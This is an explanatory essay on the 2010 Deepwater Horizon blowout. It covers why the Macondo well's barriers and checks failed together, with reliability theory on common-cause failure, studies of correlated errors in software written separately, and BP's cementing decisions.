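# Deepwater Horizon and the correlated failure of well-control barriers

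## The Macondo well, its barriers and the blowout of 20 April 2010

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig that drilled in the Gulf of Mexico for the oil company BP. On the evening of 20 April 2010, its crew was closing up a newly drilled well, which BP called Macondo, 48 miles from shore and under almost 5,000 feet of water. Oil and gas got into the well from the rock at its bottom, rushed up to the rig and caught fire. Drillers call such an uncontrolled release a blowout. Eleven of the 126 people on board died. The rig sank about 36 hours later, and oil ran into the Gulf for nearly three months.

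BP and its contractors protected the well with heavy fluid inside it, a lining of steel and cement, a stack of emergency valves on top, and people whose job was to notice trouble. Most of these safeguards failed within a single day.

### Two pressures

Oil and gas in a deep reservoir fill the pores of the rock, and the weight of everything above puts them under pressure, which engineers call pore pressure. A well gives these fluids a way out, so the driller keeps the hole full of drilling mud, a liquid dense enough to exert more than the pore pressure. If the mud is too light, oil, gas or water flows from the rock into the well. Drillers call this a kick, and a kick that nobody stops becomes a blowout.

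Mud can be too heavy, though. Rock also has a fracture pressure, at which it cracks, and mud that presses harder than this drains into the cracks. The crew then loses part of the column that was holding back the reservoir. The mud's pressure therefore has to stay between these two values, which both change with depth.

The pressure at the bottom of a column of fluid increases with the fluid's density and the column's height. In pounds per square inch (psi), it is about 0.052 times the density in pounds per gallon (ppg) times the depth in feet. Seawater has a density of 8.6 ppg. According to *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, BP's engineers needed mud of about 14.0 ppg to balance the reservoir at Macondo. But mud exerts more pressure while pumps are circulating it, and the engineers calculated that if they drilled further,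 its effective density would reach nearly 14.5 ppg, enough to risk cracking the rock. At 18,193 feet, where the rock had already cracked once, those densities give pressures of roughly 13,200 and 13,700 psi. On these figures, BP had a margin of about 500 psi, less than 4 percent of the total pressure.

### Barriers and checks

A barrier physically stops oil and gas from leaving the reservoir. During drilling, mud serves as a barrier. It also cools the drill bit and carries crushed rock up to the rig, where the crew cleans the mud and pumps it back down. Because the mud circulates, the crew can compare the amount pumped down with the amount that returns, and a surplus suggests that fluid from the reservoir is entering the well.

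As a well gets deeper, the mud needed to hold back fluids in the deep rock eventually becomes too heavy for the weaker rock higher up to bear. The crew then stops drilling and lines the hole with steel pipe, or casing, which shields the upper rock from the mud and keeps high-pressure fluids out of the well. Each new string of casing has to pass through the one before it, so the well narrows from three feet or more across at the top to ten inches or less at the bottom.

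Cement seals the annulus, the ring-shaped gap between the casing and the rock. The crew pumps liquid cement down the inside of the casing, out at the bottom and back up into the annulus, where it sets. Some of it stays inside the lowest length of casing, called the shoe track. The cement at the bottom of the Macondo well therefore had to block two routes, one up the outside of the casing and one up the inside.

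The blowout preventer (BOP) is a stack of valves on the wellhead at the seabed, and everything that enters or leaves the well passes through it. The Deepwater Horizon's BOP was more than five storeys high. It had two rubber rings that could squeeze shut around the drill pipe and five sets of steel rams. One set, the blind shear ram, had blades to cut the drill pipe and seal the well completely. A BOP stays open during ordinary work and blocks flow only when a person or an automatic system closes it. According to the National Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), a ram takes 40 seconds to a minute to close.

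Even a minute's delay in responding to a kick can matter, because gas expands as it rises. One barrel of gas at the Macondo wellhead could become more than a hundred on its way up to the rig. The expanding gas pushes mud out of the top, which lowers the pressure on the gas and makes it expand faster. Closing the BOP around the pipe and pumping in heavier mud is routine if the crew catches the kick early, but the crew's options shrink quickly after that.

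Catching a kick early depends on checks, which are the tests and monitoring that show whether a barrier is holding. Checks help only if someone acts on the results. On a rig, the driller and a specialist called a mudlogger monitor the volume of mud in the tanks, the flow into and out of the well, and the pressure in the drill pipe.

The most important check at Macondo came from the work the crew was doing that day, which was temporary abandonment. In temporary abandonment, the operator secures a finished well so that the large drilling rig can leave and a smaller, cheaper rig can later prepare the well for production. At Macondo, this meant replacing the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet below sea level and then removing the riser, the long pipe that joined the rig to the BOP. Replacing 14.0 ppg mud with 8.6 ppg seawater over that height reduces the pressure at the bottom of the well by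 0.052 × 5.4 × 8,367, or about 2,350 psi, which is also the National Commission's figure. The well is then underbalanced, meaning that the fluid in it exerts less pressure than the reservoir, and only the solid barriers hold back the oil and gas.

Before committing to that, the crew can try it out with a negative pressure test, in which it lowers the pressure inside the well, closes the well and watches. If fluid flows out or the pressure rises again, something is leaking in past the cement.

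### The companies and the regulator

BP was the operator, the company that holds the lease, designs the well and directs the work. It paid a little over $34 million for the lease in March 2008. Two partners also held shares in the well, Anadarko with 25 percent and MOEX with 10 percent. BP's engineers in Houston specified how to drill the well, and two BP "well site leaders" directed the work on the rig in alternating 12-hour shifts. Only seven of the 126 people on board worked for BP.

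Transocean owned the rig and employed 79 of the people on it, including the drillers, who ran the machinery and watched the well, and the toolpushers, who supervised the drillers. Transocean was also responsible for maintaining the BOP, which Cameron had built. Halliburton designed and pumped the cement. Its subsidiary Sperry Drilling supplied the mudloggers, so one corporate group had staff working on both a barrier and a check. Another contractor, M-I SWACO, supplied the mud.

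The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency of the US Department of the Interior. It sold BP the lease, approved the drilling plan and the permit in the spring of 2009, and set rules for operations such as cement plugs and pressure tests. After the blowout the government reorganised and renamed the agency.

### From the lost mud to the explosion

A different Transocean rig, the Marianas, began the well in October 2009 and had to leave after a hurricane damaged it. The Deepwater Horizon resumed drilling in February 2010. On 9 April the pressure of the mud cracked the rock at 18,193 feet, and mud drained away. The crew plugged the cracks with 172 barrels of thick fluid, and BP decided to stop at 18,360 feet, well short of the 20,200 it had planned. (The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, in *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012), date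 a loss of mud to 4 April, at a slightly different depth. The order of events is the same either way.)

For five days the well was stable, with the mud holding back the reservoir, while BP took measurements. BP concluded that the rock contained at least 50 million barrels of oil and decided to install casing so that it could produce the oil later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April, early afternoon | The crew finishes lowering the last string of casing. |
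| 20 April, 12:40 a.m. | Halliburton's and Transocean's crews finish pumping the cement. |
| Noon | The crew raises the pressure inside the casing and it holds. This tests the casing but not the cement at the bottom. |
| 5 to 8 p.m. | The crew runs the negative pressure test. Pressure in the drill pipe keeps coming back, but BP's well site leaders and the crew conclude that the well is sound. |
| 8:02 p.m. | The crew starts replacing the mud in the riser with seawater. |
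| About 8:50 p.m. | The well becomes underbalanced, and oil and gas begin to flow in. |
| 9:40 to 9:43 p.m. | Mud spews onto the rig floor. The crew starts closing the BOP. |
| About 9:49 p.m. | The first explosion. |
| 22 April | The rig sinks. |

BP's plan included another cement plug higher in the well, but the crew was to set it only after the seawater was in. So from 8:02 p.m., as the crew removed the mud with the BOP open, the well depended more and more on the cement at the bottom, and from about 8:50 nothing else was holding the reservoir back. That cement had not sealed. The people on the rig had misread the test that showed this, and they then missed signs of inflow for most of an hour. Gas was already above the BOP by the time they activated it, and it did not shut the well.

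### The toll and the inquiries

Nine of the dead worked for Transocean and two for M-I SWACO. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, in its *Macondo Investigation Report Overview* (2014), counts 17 others with serious injuries, while the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council count 16. Both estimate the spill at about 5 million barrels.

The dead included the driller and both assistant drillers on duty, and the toolpusher supervising them. They were most of the people who were watching the well, and nobody could ask them afterwards what they had seen or why they had carried on. The full data from Transocean's monitoring system was also lost with the rig. The surviving data is a smaller set that Sperry's system was sending ashore, and it only approximates what the men had on their screens.

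Six inquiries did most of the reconstruction, with unequal access to evidence. BP published its own in September 2010, with access to its own staff and files and an obvious stake in the findings. President Obama created the National Commission in May 2010, and it reported in January 2011. Its Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit, followed with a longer technical account. They had no subpoena power and relied on the companies' cooperation, which Bartlit's team thought sufficient, but they finished before the forensic examination of the BOP was complete. The Coast Guard and the Interior Department ran a joint inquiry, took testimony at hearings and commissioned that examination from the Norwegian firm DNV. Their final report called the failure of the cement a central cause, as the Oil & Gas Journal noted in *Report cites decisions, multiple causes for Macondo well blowout, oil spill* (2011). At the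 Interior Secretary's request, the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council convened 15 experts, who drew on BP's and Transocean's own investigations among other evidence. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, complained in December 2010 that Transocean and Cameron had better access to the BOP than it did. It released its volumes on the accident between June 2014, when it published *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed*, and April 2016, the date of the executive summary of its *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well*. Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana heard two months of trial in early 2013 and issued the 153-page *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014).

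The judge had to decide who was at fault in law, a narrower question than the engineers'. He assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton, as AFP (2014) reported. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) restated his finding that the discharge of oil resulted from BP's gross negligence and willful misconduct. These percentages don't measure how much each failure contributed physically. The inquiries that followed DNV's examination deserve more weight on the BOP than the National Commission, which said it was too early to judge. The Commission's work on the cement and the pressure test is harder to improve on, partly because members of BP's Macondo team met repeatedly with Bartlit's investigators.

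The National Commission's account leaves unclear whether the barriers at Macondo happened to fail together or failed for connected reasons. It wrote that "separate risk factors, oversights, and outright mistakes" combined to overwhelm the safeguards, which sounds like several pieces of bad luck on one day. In the next sentence, it traced most of those mistakes to a single failure of management. If that is right, the cement, the people reading the test and the BOP never backed one another up as fully as their number suggested.

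## What it means for safety barriers to fail independently

Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. If P(A) is the probability that barrier A fails, and P(A | B) is the probability that A fails given that barrier B has failed, then independence means that P(A | B) equals P(A). The probability that both fail is always P(B) × P(A | B). If the failures are independent, this becomes P(B) × P(A), so an engineer can find the joint risk by multiplying the two failure probabilities.

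Layered protection looks strong mostly because the failure probabilities of independent barriers multiply. Suppose a system has three barriers, and each fails once in every 100 demands, or occasions when it has to work. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that the second barrier fails half the time when the first has failed, and the third fails four times in five when both others have. All three then fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.004, or once in 250 demands. Each barrier can still fail only once in 100 demands overall, so checking the barriers one at a time would not distinguish the two systems.

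Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme example with ten safety layers that each fail one time in ten. All ten will fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the layers add no protection.

Dependence can also reduce risk. If the failure of one barrier makes a crew more careful with the next, P(A | B) is lower than P(A), which engineers call negative dependence. The danger comes from positive dependence, where one failure makes another more likely.

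### Barriers and checks fail differently

Two barriers protect a system as long as either holds. A check, such as a pressure test, can only detect that a barrier has failed, and it can miss the failure. Suppose a seal leaks on one job in 100 and a pressure test misses one leak in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected leak in 1,000 jobs, but only if the test misses one in ten of the leaks that this particular seal produces. If the test is hardest to read on the jobs most likely to leave a leak, undetected leaks will be more frequent than that.

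In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a way to measure independence in software, where one AI model may write a program and another check it. He divides the rate at which the checker misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws planted by someone else. A ratio of 1 means the builder and checker fail independently. A higher ratio means the checker is worse at catching the mistakes the builder tends to make.

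A check that finds a leak is of little use without another barrier to contain it. A false pass can be worse than no check, because people may rely on it to remove a working barrier, as the crew at Macondo did when they replaced the mud with seawater. Counting three barriers and two checks as five layers of protection therefore overstates the protection.

### Four kinds of dependence

Reliability engineers have studied failures with a shared origin for about five decades without agreeing on one definition, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Four kinds of dependence are worth separating because each calls for a different remedy.

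A **shared part** is the easiest cause of joint failure to see. Two pressure sensors may measure the pressure in a vessel through the same small pipe, and if solids plug the pipe, neither sensor detects a rise. Giving one sensor its own pipe would fix this, but better sensors or a third sensor on the same pipe would not.

Now give each sensor its own pipe, and suppose that a technician miscalibrates both on the same afternoon. This is a **common cause**: one condition raises the failure probability of both sensors, although nothing physical connects them. Rausand and Lundteigen split such a cause into a root cause, here the calibration error, and a coupling factor, here the fact that the same person did both jobs. The company can attack either. A better calibration procedure makes each sensor more reliable. Sending a different technician to the second sensor leaves each one as fallible as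 before but makes it less likely that both are wrong. (Their own example puts the plugged pipe under common causes too. The difference matters in practice because the pipe appears on a drawing of the plant and the technician's afternoon doesn't.)

In a **cascading failure**, one failure worsens the conditions under which the next barrier has to work. For example, if two pumps share a load and one stops, the other has to move twice as much water and can overheat and stop as well. This can happen even if the pumps have different makers and maintenance crews. The remedy is to make each pump strong enough for the whole load and to test it at that load. The same problem can affect a blowout preventer if it has to close on oil and gas already rushing through it.

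A **shared belief** can also make several checks fail together. Suppose an inspector sees an odd reading and tells a colleague that this gauge always sticks. The colleague sees the same reading and passes it because of that explanation. Ten more inspectors who had heard the explanation would add little, and a second gauge might not help either if they explained away its reading too. It helps to decide in advance which readings count as a failure, or to have the colleague write down a judgement before hearing anyone else's. Ghanem similarly argues that people who review a machine's work no longer have an independent view once they have read its verdict.

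One accident can involve several of these. For example, a designer in a hurry might run both sensors off one pipe. The hurry is then a common cause, and the pipe it led to is a shared part.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers who cannot list every common cause often use a single number to cover the ones they have missed. The engineer K. N. Fleming introduced the best-known method, the beta-factor model, in 1975. It divides a unit's failures into two portions. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every unit in the group at once, and the remaining 1 − β affects units separately. If two identical units each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail is approximately

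βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 if the units failed independently. Common causes account for more than nine tenths of the 0.0011, though they cause only one in ten of each unit's failures.

Adding a third identical unit changes the second term to ((1 − β)p)³, which is less than a millionth, but the first term stays at 0.001. The third unit therefore reduces the risk only from about 0.0011 to 0.0010. Reducing β lowers the risk far more. At β = 0.01, the probability that two units both fail is about 0.0002.

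The 0.1 in this example is at the pessimistic end of normal practice. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, has a checklist of 37 questions that gives a β between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and for the valves and other devices that act on their signals. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, ranges from 0.1 percent under the best conditions to 30 percent under the worst, and it gives operating procedures more weight than physical separation. These values come largely from expert judgement. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in IEC 61508 look arbitrary and that improving the answers to one or two questions may not change the result.

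The model is also crude. It covers single failures and the failure of the whole group, but nothing in between, as the NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, explains in its handbook for risk analysts. Nuclear operators now mostly use models that also cover two units out of three failing together. Both the operators and the NRC still apply the underlying idea of conditional probability. When inspectors find that one component is deficient, the NRC also adjusts its estimate of the probability that the matching components in the same system fail from a common cause.

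These models mostly cover similar parts that do the same job within one system, because operators collect failure data that way. Different parts can also share a weakness. In 1998, for example, packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. Because data on such cases are so scarce, the NRC advises analysts to treat them as an uncertainty rather than model them explicitly. The cement, the pressure test and the blowout preventer at Macondo had much less in common than two pumps do. No published β covers such a group, but that does not mean β is zero.

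### An invented example of a common cause

A common cause can make several failures more likely without disabling any barrier outright. For example, a hypothetical company might rely on three barriers in every job. On 90 percent of jobs, the crew has enough time, and each barrier fails with probability 0.01. On the other 10 percent, the crew is hurried, and each barrier fails with probability 0.2.

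Averaged over all jobs, each barrier fails with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.029. An analyst who knew only this average and assumed independence would cube it and expect all three barriers to fail on about 0.000024 of jobs, or one in 41,000. The true figure comes from working out each kind of job separately:

0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.0008

All three barriers fail on one job in 1,250, about 33 times as often as the analyst expected. Nearly all of these triple failures happen on hurried jobs.

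Within each kind of job, the failures are independent. On a hurried job, each barrier fails with probability 0.2 whether or not the others fail. The failures become dependent only when hurried and unhurried jobs are mixed, because a failure is then evidence about which kind of job this is. Once the first barrier has failed, the probability that the job was hurried rises from 0.10 to 0.69. The probability that the second barrier fails therefore rises from 0.029 to 0.14, and if the second also fails, the probability that the third fails is almost 0.2.

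The probability that two barriers both fail equals the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance, which measures how much those rates rise and fall together. This is Ghanem's form of a rule that goes back to work by Eckhardt and Lee in the 1980s. For two barriers at the invented company, the product is 0.00084 and the covariance is 0.00325, so the analyst would miss about four fifths of the risk by leaving out the covariance.

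The example also suggests which remedies work. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would cut the joint failure rate by a factor of five, although the barrier's average failure rate would imply a factor of 34. Halving the number of hurried jobs would halve the joint rate. Making just one of the three existing barriers unaffected by hurry, so that it always failed with probability 0.01, would cut the joint rate by a factor of about 20.

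This result depends on how much hurry raises each barrier's failure probability. If hurry raised it only from 0.01 to 0.03, triple failures would be about twice as common as the analyst expected, rather than 33 times as common. One therefore needs evidence of how much hurry affected each barrier, as well as evidence that the company was in a hurry.

### Programs written separately that failed together

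People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Software engineers once assumed otherwise in a method called N-version programming, in which several teams write their own program for the same task, all the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority answer. The idea came from hardware, where a spare part protects against failure because parts wear out at different times. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) point out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that this does not imply a spare program protects against design errors.

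In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, statistically tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random test cases, a different set for each program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared every answer with that of a 28th program, which earlier researchers had tested heavily.

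Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of cases, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates implied that two or more would fail on the same case about 126 times by chance. The researchers counted 1,255 such cases, including two on which eight programs failed at once. They rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level by a wide margin.

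The students had not copied from one another. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every fault that several programs shared turned up at both universities, some 3,000 miles apart. For example, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson considered the specification sound and suspected that some parts of any problem are harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

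Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had developed N-version programming, and three of his former students responded with hostility in a series of papers, arguing that the experiment had not tested the method properly. The critics, whom Knight and Leveson quote at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, called the experiment a classroom exercise on a small problem, with too little testing and no disciplined development process. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

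Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong measure. A voting system fails when several programs give wrong answers to the same input, and quite different faults can cause this. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence, and added that its 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the six programs were nearly the same design.

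Knight and Leveson had the stronger case on the narrow question of independence. A NASA-led group had 20 programs written at four universities, using methods close to those of the UCLA study, and Knight and Leveson report that it reached the same conclusion. The group's published paper, by Eckhardt and colleagues, lists both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, as authors. The complaint about students and small programs has some merit, but it applied to the critics' experiments as well. Knight and Leveson had themselves said their result might not extend to other programs.

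Their experiment also showed that voting greatly reduced failures. The average program failed on 0.0007 of cases, and the average group of three failed on 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, the groups of three would have done much better, failing on only about a millionth of cases.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. AI coding tools running 23 different models wrote programs from the original specification, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be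 bigger than the smallest circle that contains them.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This average slightly overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures and was easy to outvote. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a group of three failed 419 times. For a larger set of programming problems, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) divides the reliability that voting added by the amount it would have added if the programs had failed independently. According to Ghanem, votes among five programs achieved less than half of the gain expected under independence.

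### The Swiss cheese picture and its critics

Accident investigators often explain layered protection by comparing the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, an image that Dung and Mai credit to a 2000 paper by the psychologist James Reason. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that layer fails, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The image shows why an imperfect layer is still worth having and why an accident usually takes more than one failure.

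The Swiss cheese diagram doesn't show why the holes line up. They must line up for any accident to happen, but the drawing looks the same whether they did so by chance or because something enlarged all of them on the same day. Fixed slices also poorly represent the invented company's hurried jobs, on which every barrier is 20 times more likely to fail than usual, or a cascade, in which a hazard passing through one slice widens the hole in the next.

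Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the software experiment, has made a related criticism of models that explain an accident as a chain of events. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarises her view that these models tend to isolate technical faults and operators' errors and overlook the wider conditions that produced them. She regards operator error as a product of the operator's environment. She wants investigators to ask which physical, managerial or regulatory constraints should have kept the system out of a dangerous state, and why nobody enforced them.

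Her objection applies to the Swiss cheese picture only when people read it as a row of unrelated lapses. The holes in the picture need not open independently, and Dung and Mai use it to introduce the question of which slices share holes. That is a fair defence of the picture, but it doesn't help a reader who only counts the slices.

Leveson also doubts that probabilities are always the best way to understand risk, and for a single well her doubt is reasonable. Knight and Leveson could compare 1,255 joint failures with an expected 126 because they had a million test cases, whereas Macondo blew out once. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even in software, experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. Macondo's barriers failed on the same day,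 but this does not prove that the failures were connected, since independent failures occasionally coincide. To establish a connection, investigators have to find a specific decision or condition that affected more than one barrier and ask whether those barriers would have held without it.

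## The cement at the bottom of the well

The weak rock at the bottom of the Macondo well affected almost every decision about its cement. Mud had cracked the rock on 9 April, and BP's engineers designed the cement job mainly to avoid cracking it again. John Guide, who led BP's wells team from Houston, later told investigators that losing fluid into the rock "was the No. 1 risk", according to the National Commission. The worry was reasonable, because cement that drained into the cracks could not have sealed off the reservoir. But most of the precautions made the cement more likely to fail in some other way.

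### Cementing a well that nobody can see into

Two flap valves, called float valves, sit near the lower end of the casing. They are propped open while the crew lowers the casing, so that mud can flow up the inside. Once the casing is in place, the crew pumps mud down fast enough to push the prop out, and the valves spring shut. Fluid can then pass down through them but not back up. The crew circulates more mud to flush out debris and loosen mud that has turned to gel.

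The mud at Macondo was oil-based, and the cement, which is water-based, may set slowly or not at all if it mixes with such mud. To keep the two apart, the crew next pumps a separating fluid, a rubber plug, the cement, a second plug and more separating fluid, and pushes them down the well with mud. The first plug lands on the float valves and bursts, letting the cement through to the shoe track and the annulus. The second plug lands without bursting and stops the flow. The crew then waits for the cement to set.

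To make a seal, the cement has to reach the right place, push out all the mud in its way and harden properly. The crew can't watch this happen miles below the rig, so it knows only how much fluid it has pumped, how much has come back and the pump pressure. If as much comes back as went down, the crew has "full returns", and the cement has probably not leaked into the rock. A pressure spike shows that a plug has landed, and a steady rise suggests that the cement has passed the bottom of the casing and is moving up the annulus. The crew can't tell from any of these signs whether mud is still in the annulus or whether the cement is sound.

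### A long string or a liner

BP had always planned to use a "long string", a single run of casing from the wellhead to the bottom of the well. The alternative was a liner, a shorter length of casing that hangs from the casing above it. A liner is easier to cement, and the engineers reconsidered using one after the rock cracked.

On 14 and 15 April, BP's team in Houston simulated the cement job with Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer who worked on the same floor. Early results suggested that they could not reliably cement a long string, so they switched to a liner. Others at BP resisted the change. An in-house expert corrected some of the inputs, the new results favoured the long string, and the team switched back.

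BP had engineering reasons to prefer the long string over a liner. A liner needs a later extension up to the wellhead, and the finished system has more places to leak over decades of production. BP also worried that fluid trapped between layers of casing would expand when hot oil flowed through the well and could crush the inner layer. The company had lost a well that way in 1999. The long string was also substantially cheaper. Bartlit's team at the National Commission thought the engineers had looked for a way to make the long string work when they should have asked which design best suited the cement job.

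### Six centralizers instead of 21

Centralizers are fittings that hold the casing in the middle of the hole. If the casing sits to one side, cement flows up the wider gap and can leave a channel of mud in the narrower one. Oil and gas can later escape along that channel.

BP's first plan called for at least 16 centralizers, and its January 2010 plan called for at least 11. Both plans were for a deeper well. On 31 March Brian Morel, a BP drilling engineer, asked the supplier Weatherford for seven to ten. Weatherford had six in stock and needed up to ten days to make more. The additional centralizers would have been ready in time, but BP settled for the six.

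On 15 April Gagliano reran his simulation with measurements of the actual hole, and it predicted that six centralizers would leave channels in the cement. With Guide out of the office, his colleague Gregg Walz got permission from Guide's superior, David Sims, to fly 15 more to the rig, and they arrived the next morning. These were a different type, which slides over the casing and relies on separate collars to hold it in place. BP's team had expected one-piece units, although Weatherford had sent drawings that showed otherwise.

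Guide objected that the loose parts could slip or jam the casing on its way down. He also wrote that fitting them would take ten hours. Walz and Sims relented, and BP used only the original six centralizers.

Guide had a valid engineering point, because casing that jams partway down a well is a serious problem. But the team relied on experience instead of analysing the risk. It did not ask the opinion of the Weatherford technician it had flown out with the parts, or ask Gagliano to model six centralizers in the positions BP had chosen. BP's own investigators later said the team had "erroneously believed" it had received the wrong parts, as Bartlit's team noted.

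Neither BP's engineers nor Gagliano thought that too few centralizers could lead to a blowout. At worst, they expected a repair in which the crew would punch holes in the casing and squeeze more cement through them. Brett Cocales, another BP engineer, wrote to Morel, "who cares, it's done, end of story", and added that they would probably get a good cement job.

Gagliano learned of the decision indirectly and ran another simulation on 18 April, which predicted mud channels and "SEVERE" gas flow. He sent it to BP that night, after the crew had begun lowering the casing. He had assumed seven evenly spaced centralizers and used the wrong reservoir pressure, so the simulation does not prove that channels formed. Halliburton insisted that correct inputs would have given the same answer, but ten months after the blowout it had not produced the results. Bartlit's team inferred that those results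 were unfavourable to the company.

### Less mud, slower pumping and less cement

Before cementing, the crew would ideally have circulated 2,760 barrels of mud, enough to bring the mud at the bottom up to the rig. A full circulation cleans the hole and lets the crew check the deepest mud for oil and gas, but it could have taken 12 hours. BP had the crew circulate about 350 barrels because it feared that longer pumping would crack the rock. BP later pointed out that the crew had done a full circulation on 16 April, before the casing went in, and had lost no mud. This is some evidence that the hole was clean, though lowering the casing could have dislodged more debris.

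BP also pumped the cement at no more than four barrels a minute. Faster pumping clears away mud better but puts more pressure on the rock.

BP's team seems to have missed that the low rates fell short of the flow the float valves needed to close, which was about six barrels a minute by Weatherford's specifications. BP's plan of 15 April called for both at least eight barrels a minute to close the valves and three barrels a minute to protect the rock. Nobody asked Weatherford for valves that closed at a lower rate, which it could easily have supplied.

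On 19 April the crew at first could not get mud to flow through the casing. On the ninth attempt the pressure reached 3,142 psi and suddenly dropped, and mud began to move. BP's team concluded that the valves had closed, although the steady flow never exceeded 4.3 barrels a minute. The pressure might instead have cleared a blockage at the bottom of the casing. Tests that BP later commissioned suggested that a brief surge could have closed the valves, but Bartlit's team said that any such closure was "by happenstance, not design". Open valves would have let cement flow back from the annulus into the casing.

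The third precaution was to use only about 60 barrels of cement, to limit the load on the rock. BP planned for the cement to reach 503 feet above the highest layer of oil or gas. The regulator required 500 feet. BP's own guidelines required 1,000 feet, unless engineers checked the height of the cement with sound-based instruments, in which case 100 feet was enough. BP's plan fell short of 1,000 feet, and BP did not do the check. With so little cement, a small amount of stray mud or a slight error in placement mattered more.

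### The foam tests

BP and Halliburton also made the cement lighter by filling most of it with nitrogen bubbles, which cut its density from 16.7 to 14.5 ppg. The bubbles have to stay small and separate until the cement hardens. If they merge, the cement can become porous enough for oil and gas to pass through, and if the gas escapes altogether, the results are unpredictable. In March a BP expert had warned Morel that contamination by oil-based mud would destabilise the foam.

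To test the foam, Halliburton's technicians let a sample harden and weighed its top and bottom. Both should have been near 14.5 ppg. A heavier sample has lost gas or never foamed properly, and a difference between top and bottom means the foam was uneven. In three of the four tests, the technicians first conditioned the cement by stirring it at high temperature.

| Test began, about | Top and bottom, ppg | Conditioning | Result | When BP received it |
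|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 16.8 and 17.6 | None | Unstable | Apparently never |
| 17 February | 15.9 and 15.9 | 2 hours | Unstable | 8 March |
| 13 April | 15.7 and 15.1 | 1.5 hours | Unstable | Never |
| 18 April | 15.0 and 15.0 | 3 hours | Arguable | 26 April |

Halliburton argued that the February tests did not apply to the final job, because the recipe tested then contained about twice as much retarder, a chemical that delays setting. This is a fair point about the final cement, but the company had seen the February recipe fail twice and had changed only the retarder and the water. The recipe it tested on 13 April was almost the same as the one it pumped. Halliburton later said that its technicians had run that test improperly, but it declined to provide a witness to explain how.

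The test of 18 April was the only one Halliburton could rely on, and even that sample was half a pound per gallon too heavy. Halliburton's technicians had also doubled the time they spent conditioning (stirring) the cement. Several industry experts told Bartlit's team that conditioning makes the cement more likely to pass and that laboratories should not do it before a foam test, because crews do not usually stir the cement that way before adding nitrogen.

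Halliburton may not have had this last result before it pumped the cement. The test began at about 2:15 a.m. on 18 April, and Halliburton first said that it took 48 hours. It would then have ended at about 2:15 a.m. on 20 April, after the crew finished pumping at 12:40 a.m. Eight months after the blowout, the company's lawyers said that the laboratory had finished early and had emailed Gagliano at 4:14 p.m. on 19 April, more than three hours before the job began. As proof, they offered a one-page spreadsheet that Bartlit's team could not decipher, and they refused to let anyone testify about it. Halliburton never showed that an engineer had looked at the result before pumping.

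BP had one failed foam test result for six weeks. Gagliano had attached it, without comment, to an email about a different string of casing, and the National Commission found no evidence that anyone at BP examined it. BP's engineers had already complained that Gagliano ran tests too late and had asked Halliburton to replace him. On 17 April Morel chose to add retarder and acknowledged that this might cause trouble with the nitrogen, but BP did not insist on seeing a foam test result before the job started. A BP representative later said, "I think we didn't appreciate the importance of the foam stability tests."

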